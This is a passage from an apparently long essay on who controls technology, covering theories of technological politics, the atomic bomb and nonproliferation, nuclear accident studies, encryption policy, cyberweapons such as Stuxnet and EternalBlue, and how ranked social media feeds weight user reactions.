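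New York's rules already barred buses from the parkways, so the low bridges added little to the restriction. Low bridges were also cheaper and suited the look of a scenic road, and buses could reach the beaches by other routes. Neff (2025), in *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, reports that historians largely discount the story. She accepts that the bridges were low and that Moses may have been a racist, but says that neither shows why he built them low. Winner stood by his account in a later preface to *The Whale and the Reactor*, citing an associate of Moses whom Caro had quoted. The associate's testimony concerns what Moses intended and does not show that the bridges kept out anyone whom the bus ban would have let in.

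Neff argues that technologies can still have politics even if this famous example is wrong. Winner's essay has better examples. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick installed moulding machines at his Chicago reaper factory to destroy the moulders' union. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and he scrapped them after three years, but by then they had helped him destroy the union.

The essay also describes a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. It suited large farms, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner did not think anyone had plotted this decline. The harvester favoured people who were already powerful, but that alone does not show that they directed its development.

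### Technology without a driver

Other theorists thought it was a mistake to look for a person in charge. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made the most sweeping case in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954 and in English in 1964. The book is about *technique*, his term for every method that people have rationally developed to be as efficient as possible, including methods of management, advertising and policing as well as machines.

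Ellul argues that once people can measure which of two methods is more efficient, they have in practice no choice, because anyone who picks the less efficient one loses to someone who doesn't. Each new method also makes others possible and causes problems that people solve with more technique. The process needs no plan or ruling group, and executives and ministers are as bound by it as anyone else.

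In a foreword to the American edition, he described his account as one of probable social trends, which people could change if enough of them recognised the threat to their freedom. He also did not claim that machines have wills.

The machine-tool case is hard to explain with Ellul's theory. Noble estimated that record-playback could do more than 90 per cent of metalworking jobs, and it needed no programmers or large computers. But numerical control was clearly better for complex aircraft parts. The more efficient method depended on whose parts were being made, and the Air Force had the money to put its own first. Ellul's theory is more convincing where competitors already agree on the goal.

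Three years before his essay on the bridges, Winner examined the idea of runaway technology in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He replaced Ellul's single process with several more specific ones. Many separate innovations can add up to a result nobody chose, which he called drift. A complicated technology works only if people rearrange things around it, as cars need roads, fuel and traffic police. People may also adjust their goals to suit the means they have, which he called reverse adaptation. For example, a large organisation with an expensive system will look for new missions for it, try to influence the politicians who regulate it, and encourage the public to want what it supplies.

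Winner's theory doesn't require machines to act on their own. He read *Frankenstein* as the story of a man who made something powerful and then refused to take responsibility for it. Elites can still have a large role in his theory, since they run the organisations, but they don't remain free to choose their goals. The aircraft companies fit this quite well. Several had simpler programming languages that suited their own work, and their staff resisted APT, but senior managers imposed it because military contracts depended on it.

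### Why plans misfire

The American sociologist Robert Merton had given the fallibility argument its first systematic form in a 1936 article, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. He was writing about deliberate action in general, and he listed five reasons why it has results that nobody foresaw.

1. Ignorance: people act before they know enough, often because finding out more would take too long.
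2. Error: they misjudge the situation, or assume that what worked before will work again.
3. Immediate interest: they want the first result so much that they do not consider later ones.
4. Basic values: they act because they think something is right, whatever follows. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic of hard work and thrift, which produced wealth that then undermined the thrift.
5. Self-defeating prediction: a public forecast changes what people do. Marx's prediction that workers would grow poorer encouraged them to organise, which helped to prevent it.

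At least three of these appear in Noble's history. MIT's engineers, few of whom had ever machined metal, made the error of thinking they could easily reproduce a machinist's skill. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts urgently and paid little attention to what the machines would cost other users. Noble also describes a faith among engineers and managers that replacing labour with capital is always good, which is close to what Merton meant by a basic value.

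Merton acknowledged that unforeseen consequences may be welcome and that foresight can succeed. He also warned that people claim afterwards to have intended whatever happened, like a rider who is thrown from his horse and says he was simply dismounting. Critics of elites may make a similar mistake when they assume that whoever gained from a technology must have planned it.

Elites can overcome some of these causes more easily than others. They can pay for research to reduce their ignorance, and they may correct an error after a first attempt fails. Immediate interest is harder to overcome, because a firm that stops to consider the distant effects of its product may lose the market to one that does not.

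### Momentum, social shaping and the Collingridge dilemma

In several theories that fall between the two sides, control over a technology depends on time or negotiation. The historian Thomas Hughes argued that technological systems respond to social pressure when young and increasingly shape their surroundings as they mature. He called this "technological momentum" and attributed it to the money, skills, careers and organisations that gather round a technology.

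Hughes's first major example, in a 1969 article, was German chemical hydrogenation. During the First World War the firm BASF built huge plants that used hydrogen at high pressure to make nitrogen compounds. After the war it looked for new products that its engineers and equipment could make, and its successor, IG Farben, went on to make petrol from coal. Cheap oil made this petrol uncompetitive. In December 1933 the firm accepted a price guarantee from the Nazi government, and Hughes argued that its commitment to the technology had helped draw it into that alliance. IG Farben still owned the technology, but its investment had limited the firm's choices.

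Numerical control gained momentum in much the same way. The Air Force created the first demand, and soon toolmakers, programmers and a consortium of large firms all had an interest in continuing it. But momentum better explains why a choice lasts than why it was made, and a single buyer, the Air Force, greatly influenced the choice of numerical control.

Researchers on the social shaping of technology study how people choose among possible designs. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued in 1984 that different groups can understand the same object differently. Athletic young men found the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s exciting because it was dangerous, while many other people simply thought it unsafe. Designers tried many alternatives before the low-wheeled safety bicycle became standard. Pinch and Bijker explain its success by how these groups came to agree, without assuming that it was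 always the best design.

Noble's history has the same structure, with machinists, managers and the Air Force wanting different things. It also supports Winner's 1993 objection that this approach follows the groups who help shape a technology and overlooks those who never get a say. Small workshops, for example, had no chance to accept or reject record-playback, because nobody offered it to them.

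David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easy to change early on, but nobody knows then which of its effects will be harmful. By the time those effects are clear, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. To keep control possible, he recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes would be cheap to discover and correct, and keeping alternatives available in case the first choice proved wrong.

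Machine tools fit the second half of Collingridge's dilemma well, since APT was hard to dislodge once it had become the standard. They fit the first half less well. Collingridge treats early ignorance as something everyone shares, but managers saw at the earliest demonstrations that the two methods would give machinists different amounts of power. They had reasons not to tell the workers, who were unaware of this because both GE and Parsons kept their projects from the unions.

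### Persuasive visions and evolving boats

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that technology can develop in many directions, and that those with power choose among them according to a vision of what technology is for. They count persuasion as a form of power, so a confident and respected person can lead a whole society the wrong way. Whether ordinary people gain depends on whether the technology makes workers more useful or replaces them, and on whether workers can bargain for a share of the gains.

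Their example of a failed vision is that of Ferdinand de Lesseps, the French promoter of the Suez Canal. He had insisted on building that canal at sea level, without locks, and it opened successfully in 1869. Ten years later he persuaded an international congress in Paris to back the same design for Panama, where the route crossed mountains, a flood-prone river and areas where malaria and yellow fever were widespread. An engineer at the congress proposed locks and a dammed lake, much like the canal the United States eventually built, but Lesseps's prestige won the congress over. His company collapsed in 1889, after about 22,000 people had died and hundreds of thousands of investors had lost their money.

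Lesseps assumed that what had worked in Egypt would work again in Panama, which is Merton's second cause of error on an enormous scale. His earlier success also made other people less likely to correct him. He was able to get the canal started without having a reliable way to finish it.

The economist Deirdre McCloskey, reviewing the book for the *Wall Street Journal*, objected to Acemoglu and Johnson's trust in government as a guide for innovation. Governments are also elites, and the book's account of how visions mislead the powerful applies to them. It would certainly apply to the Air Force, whose money did the most to set the direction of machine tools. Acemoglu and Johnson propose giving workers and citizens more power to challenge whoever chooses the direction of technology, and Kongsberg is a small example of this.

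In *Are We Losing Control?*, the computer engineer Edward Lee answers no, because "we can't lose what we don't have". He rejects the assumption that anyone chooses technology's direction, and calls the belief that technology results from deliberate design "digital creationism". He argues that technology and people evolve together, with engineers supplying the mutations. In his view, programmers' tools and existing software shape their work more than their own decisions do, and users then determine what survives. He cites the French philosopher Alain, who wrote that the sea designs the fishing boats of Brittany, because bad boats sink and nobody copies them.

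He thinks people still have some influence over technology. He writes that gentle nudging can turn even a supertanker, and that laws that educate users may work as well as laws that restrict producers.

The economist Edith Penrose had raised the main objection to arguments of this kind in 1952, when some of her colleagues were comparing firms to organisms. She wrote that innovations can be explained as deliberate attempts to do something, but not as chance mutations. Parsons was trying to cut rotor blades and wing panels, and the GE engineers were trying to automate a lathe. Their attempts were deliberate, even though the results were not what they expected.

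A second difficulty is that a single buyer may decide which designs survive. Numerical control survived its first years, when hardly any toolmaker would invest in it, because the Air Force bought the machines and paid its contractors to learn to use them. Lee is right that no designer decides everything about a technology, but control doesn't require that. A buyer with the Air Force's power has a good deal of control over where a technology goes, even if it cannot foresee what people will do with the technology on the shop floor.

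## Nuclear weapons, encryption and cyberweapons: what states could keep to themselves

### Who decided about the bomb

The US Air Force influenced the design of machine tools by being their biggest buyer. The American government had far more power over the atomic bomb, because it was the only buyer, owned the plants and decided who could know about the work. But the project had begun with physicists, who urged the government to build a bomb before Germany did. By 1945 some of them wanted a say in how the government used it.

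In June 1945 a committee of scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote to the Secretary of War. The *Franck Report* (1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations, before any use against Japan. It argued that a surprise attack would reduce other countries' trust in the United States and so make an agreement on controlling nuclear weapons less likely. The committee asked political leaders to weigh the question rather than leave it to military tactics alone, but it didn't claim a veto for scientists.

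The government rejected the proposal. The committee advising President Truman on the bomb heard from scientists mainly through a small panel, which *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, describes as the connection between the scientists and the policy makers. Arthur Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, two of the government's leading scientific advisers, favoured immediate military use, according to CERN Courier. Because scientists disagreed, the government could follow those whose advice suited it. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August.

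Congress then made the state's authority permanent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new government commission ownership of nuclear materials and the plants that made them. It also made information about weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and stopped most sharing with Britain, whose scientists had worked on the bomb. Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, but in 1954 the commission withdrew his security clearance, partly because he had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. He then lost access to secret work in his field.

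### The American monopoly

The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. The American monopoly lasted just over four years, much less than most officials expected.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | When a rival would have the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Franck's committee | June 1945 | Three or four years after the first American demonstration |
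| General Leslie Groves, head of the bomb project | November 1945 | Probably 15 to 20 years, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| CIA | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| Arthur Compton | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, and possibly not before 1970 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

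Truman thought the Soviets would "never" build an atomic bomb, according to the online magazine War on the Rocks. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, points out that the people with the most secret information tended to make the least accurate forecasts. Groves knew, as most forecasters did not, that an Anglo-American trust he had set up controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. He also had a low opinion of Soviet industry. He was right that the shortage of uranium would slow the Soviet project, but the metal turned out to be fairly common once people looked for it.

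The CIA made the same mistake despite having better evidence. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) describes reports from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld in Soviet-occupied Germany. By January 1947 the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only use for that much pure calcium was extracting uranium metal. Analysts calculated that the Soviets could be making 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but set the calculation aside because pre-war geological surveys suggested the country didn't have enough uranium. In fact the Soviets had been mining uranium deposits in the Urals since 1946.

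In a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the test, the agency again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. The agency's director later said it had been wrong by only a "few months", according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, but that is true only of the earliest date the agency had thought possible.

Spies had helped the Soviets. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall both passed on secrets from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, and neither knew about the other. Groves's security forces opened mail and listened to telephone calls there but caught no spies, as Wellerstein notes in *Why spy?* (2015). The first Soviet bomb was almost identical in design to the one the Americans had tested in 1945. The US Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (OSTI, 1995)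 estimates that spying probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months.

If that estimate is right, the Soviets would have had a bomb in late 1950 or early 1951 without any spies. This is close to what Bethe and Seitz predicted, and more than two years before the CIA's most probable date. Spying therefore explains less than half of the CIA's error. Gordin thinks the forecasters' larger mistake was to overlook Stalin's power to direct an impoverished economy towards the bomb, strip factories from Eastern Europe and send prospectors across Central Asia, regardless of the harm to his population. Soviet scientists also knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known when they started.

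### Why so few states have the bomb

In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). The actual number in 1975 was about seven, counting India, which had tested a device in 1974, and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists nine nuclear-armed states in January 2026, with about 12,187 warheads between them. The United States and Russia hold almost 86 per cent of these.

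Kennedy gave his forecast as a warning while arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and he expected those numbers "unless we are successful". Governments acted on such warnings, so the forecast may have been what Merton called a self-defeating prediction. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed a partial test ban that summer. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. The United States promised to defend many of its allies, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons programmes. South Africa later built six bombs and then dismantled them. Many other countries could probably have built a bomb but never tried, and their restraint is little evidence that the nuclear powers were stopping them.

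Still, limiting the number of nuclear-armed states would have been much harder if bombs were easy to make. A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only about 7 kilograms in every tonne of natural uranium are uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. It is chemically almost identical to the rest of the uranium, so a plant has to separate the two by a difference in weight of about 1 per cent, repeating the process many times. To make plutonium, a state needs a nuclear reactor and a plant to extract it from dangerously radioactive fuel.

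According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, by the end of 1945 the US government had spent about $1,188 million on Oak Ridge, where it enriched uranium, $390 million on Hanford, where it made plutonium, and $74 million on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapon. The two production sites together cost about 21 times as much as the laboratory. Fuchs could give the Soviets a design, but they still had to build their own mines, reactors and factories.

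American officials saw early on that this gave them something to control. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a 1946 government study, observed that the problem would be "vastly more difficult" if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. But it concluded that inspection could not give reasonable security if nations ran the dangerous plants, so it recommended giving those plants to an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan based on the report, and governments later relied on inspection instead.

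Inspection has worked better than the study expected, but it has had serious failures. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In the 1970s, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took designs from the Netherlands for centrifuges, the spinning machines that most enrichment plants now use. He later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya spent years buying parts but gave up in 2003 without a working plant, which again suggests that getting the designs was the easier step.

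Because the work takes years and needs large sites, other states have time to notice it and respond. They have used sanctions, negotiation and sometimes force. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025. But states cannot always stop a programme they have noticed. Pakistan and North Korea built bombs even though other governments knew about their programmes and objected.

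The nuclear states as a group have therefore kept much control over access to the bomb, even though the United States could not keep it to itself. They have had less control over its effects. Franck's committee had predicted that using the bomb without an agreement would start an arms race, and the world's stockpile peaked at around 70,000 warheads in the 1980s. Kristensen and Korda report that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

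### Keeping the weapons from going off

The behaviour of nuclear weapons is also hard to control, because the weapons must always work when a leader orders their use and never go off otherwise, and these goals conflict. For example, keeping bombers on constant alert makes them more likely to survive a surprise attack, but also more likely to crash with bombs on board.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems combine interactive complexity, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways nobody expected, with tight coupling, meaning that this happens too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators misread a series of small faults until part of the reactor core melted.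 He argued that safety devices may not help, because each one adds more parts that can interact.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, all of which did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. Their account, which became known as high-reliability theory, attributes these records to leaders who put safety first, backup for people and equipment, freedom for trained staff to act on the spot, and constant learning from mistakes.

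The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using declassified records and interviews about American nuclear forces. He chose a hard case for Perrow, since no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident. If high-reliability theory was right, the records should have shown few close calls, backups that worked, and commanders who learned from errors.

He found many close calls instead. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which was the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed that war had started. Duluth then reported that there was no attack, and an officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to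 stop the planes.

Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two.

A 1968 accident supports Perrow's argument about backups. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if the base stopped transmitting, the crew could report whether it still existed. That January the bomber caught fire and crashed on the ice a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs on board. Their conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. If the bomber had hit the base, or one of its bombs had caused a nuclear explosion, commanders would have lost the radar and its backup together, and the loss would have looked like the start of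 a Soviet attack.

Sagan also found that officers had reasons to hide mistakes or explain them away, because an honest report might damage a career or a command. This weakened the learning that high-reliability theory depends on. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better, though he accepted that good management had prevented some accidents. La Porte replied in 1994 that his group had described how certain organisations achieved good records and had never claimed to have found a way to achieve perfect safety.

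Perrow could be right even though the worst has not happened, because a clean record rules out less than it seems to. If an accident has a constant chance *p* of happening each year, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the 81 years since 1945, this falls below 5 per cent only when *p* is above about 3.6 per cent, so even a yearly risk of one in 30 would be compatible with the record. So would a risk close to zero, and the true figure has surely changed as engineers added coded locks and safer explosives. The close calls Sagan documented are valuable because they provide more evidence about the risk than a count of disasters that did not occur.

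### Encryption

The American government also tried to control strong encryption, but it had far fewer means of doing so. Encryption scrambles a message mathematically so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, the sender and recipient had to share a secret key safely in advance, which was practical for armies and embassies but not for strangers.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, researchers at Stanford University, published a way round this called public-key cryptography. Each person has two keys, one public and one private. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message, but only the private key will unscramble it. Three researchers at MIT produced a practical version, known as RSA, the following year. RSA relies on a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is simple, for example, but finding those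 two numbers when you know only 3,233 takes some searching. When the two numbers are primes hundreds of digits long, no known method can find them on an ordinary computer in any useful time.

Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had discovered much the same methods between 1970 and 1974. The agency kept them secret until 1997, but the secrecy gained it little because researchers elsewhere discovered them independently within a few years. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, warned a professional society that publishing such work might break the law on arms exports. The researchers presented their work anyway.

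The government's most ambitious attempt to keep access to private messages was the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993. Manufacturers would put the chip in telephones to encrypt calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government bodies would each hold half of it. Police with legal authority could get both halves and listen to the calls. Using the chip was voluntary, but the government hoped to make it the standard by buying large numbers of the telephones, much as the Air Force had done with numerical control.

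The plan had several weaknesses. The government kept the encryption method secret, so outside experts could not check it properly. Foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone that the US government could tap, and American companies expected to lose sales. People could also get strong encryption without the chip by using PGP, a free program that the programmer Phil Zimmermann had released in 1991 and that soon spread abroad. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could keep the chip's encryption while disabling the part that gave police access. The telephones found few buyers apart from the government, and by 1996 the plan was effectively dead.

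Export controls lasted longer. The United States classed strong encryption as a weapon, and for most of the 1990s companies could generally export software only with keys of 40 bits or fewer. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a user can make a message much harder to crack with almost no extra computation. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that could test about 90 billion keys a second.

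| Key length | Possible keys | Time to test them all at 90 billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁰ years |

The rules therefore left foreign customers with very weak protection, unless they bought from a company in another country or downloaded a free program such as PGP. Customs officials investigated Zimmermann for three years over the spread of PGP and dropped the case in 1996. MIT Press had by then published the program's code as a book, which people could legally mail abroad and scan. American software companies complained that they were losing business, and a graduate student, Daniel Bernstein, persuaded a federal court that code was speech. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export most consumer encryption of any strength after a single review.

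Companies then did more than campaigners to bring strong encryption to the public. In 2016 WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption for about a billion users, which meant that even WhatsApp could not read their messages. The public gained this protection, but a few large companies, themselves an elite, decided when it arrived and what form it took.

States have kept other ways of getting information. They can collect records of who contacted whom, seize unlocked phones or hack into devices. In 2020, French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and read its messages without requiring a weakness in everyone else's phones. By 2023, Europol, the European Union's police agency, had linked the operation to more than 6,500 arrests.

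### Police access and the telephone breaches

A 1994 law requires American telephone companies to build systems for carrying out court-ordered wiretaps. In late 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers working for the Chinese government had broken into several of these companies. The campaign is known as Salt Typhoon, and China denies responsibility. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said the hackers had stolen call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. A White House official later said the hackers had broken into nine American companies. In August 2025 the FBI said they had targeted organisations in more than 80 countries.

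This supports the warning, made by computer scientists since the Clipper proposal, that a way in for the police can also become a way in for others. CISA itself advised people at high risk to use end-to-end encrypted messaging. But the hackers got in through the companies' wider networks, and wiretap systems were only part of what they reached. The breaches show that large, well-funded companies failed to protect an existing system for police access, though they do not prove that nobody could design a secure one. A system giving access to encrypted messages would be an even more attractive target.

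Police also have a serious argument for access, because end-to-end encryption can leave investigators with nothing to read even when a judge has approved a search, including in cases of terrorism and child abuse. Governments have therefore continued to press companies. In January 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, according to press reports, and in February Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers. In August the American director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the order, but by October newspapers were reporting a new one that covered only British users.

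In November 2025 European Union governments agreed a negotiating position on a law against child abuse material. They left out compulsory scanning of private messages, which earlier drafts had included and several countries had opposed. Britain's demands on Apple show how a state can influence encryption even though it can't control the mathematics. Anyone in Britain could still download another encryption program, but most people use what comes with their phone.

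### Cyberweapons

In June 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer program that had damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it had disabled about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Journalists, citing officials, have attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has formally admitted responsibility.

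Stuxnet also spread well beyond Natanz. By September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, around 60 per cent of them in Iran. It did little harm elsewhere, because its makers had designed it to damage only equipment arranged like that at Natanz. They kept considerable control over what it did, but they couldn't stop anyone who found a copy from studying it. It's unclear how well Stuxnet served their purpose. Iran replaced the centrifuges, and the analyst Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that the country's enrichment capacity had kept growing during the attack.

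A leak from the NSA did far more damage. The agency had discovered a flaw in Microsoft Windows and built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that the agency had used the tool for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, whose identity is still unknown, published EternalBlue. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

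On 12 May 2017 attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and displayed a ransom demand. A British researcher largely halted it on the first day, but it reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 hospital trusts, and the health department later put the cost to the National Health Service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage ran from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion, while the attackers collected less than $150,000 in the first months. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

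The NotPetya attack followed on 27 June and also used EternalBlue. It destroyed data, and its ransom demand was fake. The American and British governments attributed it to Russian military intelligence, which had aimed it at Ukraine. It spread through companies that did business there and disabled the systems of the Danish shipping firm Maersk, which estimated its losses at up to $300 million. The American drug company Merck lost about $870 million. Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company, also reported an attack. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

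The NSA lost control of who could use EternalBlue, and a hostile state then used it to damage companies in the United States. NotPetya's makers may have accepted some damage outside Ukraine, but they had little apparent reason to hit a Russian oil company. Leaking a cyberweapon, unlike leaking a bomb design, also lets people repair the flaw it exploits. The leaked tool may soon stop working, even for its original owner, against anyone who keeps their software up to date.

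Powerful states still have advantages. Max Smeets argues in *No Shortcuts* (2022) that a military cyber force depends much more on skilled people, organisation and preparation than on a stock of tools. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of one plant, and they reportedly tested the program on real centrifuges first. Anyone with a copy of Stuxnet would have needed to do similar work to sabotage a different factory. EternalBlue, however, worked against millions of ordinary computers, so a copy was immediately dangerous.

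### What makes access controllable

These technologies differ in how cheaply people can copy them, how visible their production is, and how many people already hold them.

| Technology | Cost of copying | Visibility of production | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | A design is cheap to copy, but each bomb needs scarce material from costly plants | High for most mines, reactors and tests, lower for centrifuge plants | Nine states |
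| Encryption | Almost nothing | Almost none | Billions of users |
| Cyberweapons | Almost nothing for the code, much more to prepare an attack on one chosen target | Almost none before use | Unknown, but many states, firms and criminals |

The number of holders matters because any one of them might leak the technology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each holder independently has a 1 per cent chance of a leak each year. The chance of at least one leak among *n* holders over *t* years is then 1 − 0.99ⁿᵗ. Over ten years, this is about 10 per cent for one holder and 60 per cent for nine, and a leak is nearly certain with 100.

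The effects of a leak depend on how easily the technology can be copied. The spies at Los Alamos saved the Soviet Union a year or more in building a bomb, but the EternalBlue leak gave people a working weapon. A file containing an AI model's weights would be as easy to copy as EternalBlue, however much it had cost to produce. Easy copying also brings on the late stage of Collingridge's dilemma very quickly, because an owner who discovers the harm can't recall the copies.

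Visibility matters mainly when states want to enforce an agreement. Inspectors can visit a reactor and weigh its fuel, and satellites can photograph a building site, but no inspector could confirm that a country had no encryption software or no secret list of flaws in Windows. A government that promised to give them up would have little assurance that its rivals had done the same.

The number of holders is partly a result of the other two features. Only nine states have the bomb, in part because it is expensive to make and hard to hide. Politics also matters, since the nuclear powers offered protection and trade to countries that went without the bomb, and nobody made a comparable offer to people for giving up encryption.

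Technical change can also weaken controls that once worked well. The wartime enrichment plants at Oak Ridge covered huge sites and used enormous amounts of electricity. Centrifuges need much less space and power, and Iran built much of Natanz before an opposition group revealed it in 2002. If engineers find a way to enrich uranium in still smaller buildings, inspectors will have more difficulty finding the plants, and the existing nuclear states will have less warning before another country joins them.

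## Social media, 2004 to 2026

Social media companies control access to their products much more firmly than the NSA controlled access to EternalBlue, because their users never receive a copy. The NSA could not get the copies of EternalBlue back once the Shadow Brokers had published it. A social media company keeps the accounts, posts and ranking software on its own computers, so it can quickly change the rules for everyone or shut out any user. A government with a radio transmitter has similar control, but the Nazis also chose their own programmes, whereas a social media company relies on its users to write what other users read.

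Mark Zuckerberg launched Facebook at Harvard in February 2004. In 2006 the company added News Feed, which gathered friends' updates into one list. The company later began to rank the updates instead of showing the newest first. Twitter introduced a ranked feed in 2016. These companies earn most of their money from advertising, so they generally earn more when people spend longer on the feed. Facebook's parent company, which also owns Instagram, renamed itself Meta in 2021.

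### How a ranked feed works

In February 2018, Facebook staff explained to news publishers how the company ranked posts. Ned Berke's notes on the online seminar (2018) list four steps. The software gathers the available posts from a user's friends and from pages the user follows. It collects signals about each post, such as who wrote it and when. It predicts how the user would react to each post. It then combines these predictions into a score and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top.

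In a simplified version with only two reactions, the score is

*w*ₗ × *p*ₗ + *w*ₖ × *p*ₖ

where *p*ₗ is the predicted chance that the user will like the post and *p*ₖ the predicted chance that they will comment on it. The company chooses the weights *w*ₗ and *w*ₖ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user in a small town could see three posts, and that a like always counts for 1.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts for 2 | Score if a comment counts for 15 |
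|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a rescued dog | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Angry post about the mayor | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Notice of new library hours | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

The dog post ranks first at the lower comment weight, but the mayor post overtakes it once a comment counts for more than about 6.7 likes, as it does at the higher weight. The posts and the user's tastes are the same in both cases. In this example, a comment from someone furious with the author counts as much as a friendly one.

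Authors then adapt in ways the company did not choose. Suppose the librarian rewrites the notice as "Who decided to shut our library on Saturdays?", which lowers the chance of a like to 0.05 and raises the chance of a comment to 0.05. With the lower weight, the new version scores 0.15, slightly worse than the original. With the company's higher weight of 15, it scores 0.80 and goes to the top. The librarian may know nothing about weights, but can see that far more people read this notice than the last one, and will probably write the next one the same way.

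Real systems predict many more reactions. Twitter published its ranking code in March 2023, which opened the system to outside audit (*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, 2026). The accompanying documentation listed weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply, so a predicted reply counted as much as 27 predicted likes.

### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). Users would see more from friends and family and less from publishers and brands, and he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed, said the software would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show those higher up.

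Documents leaked in 2021 revealed how the company measured a meaningful interaction. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without comment earned 5, and a substantial comment earned 30. By setting these weights, a few managers and engineers changed what more than two billion people saw. Publishers had no say, and many lost much of their audience. This is some of the strongest evidence that an owner can direct users' attention.

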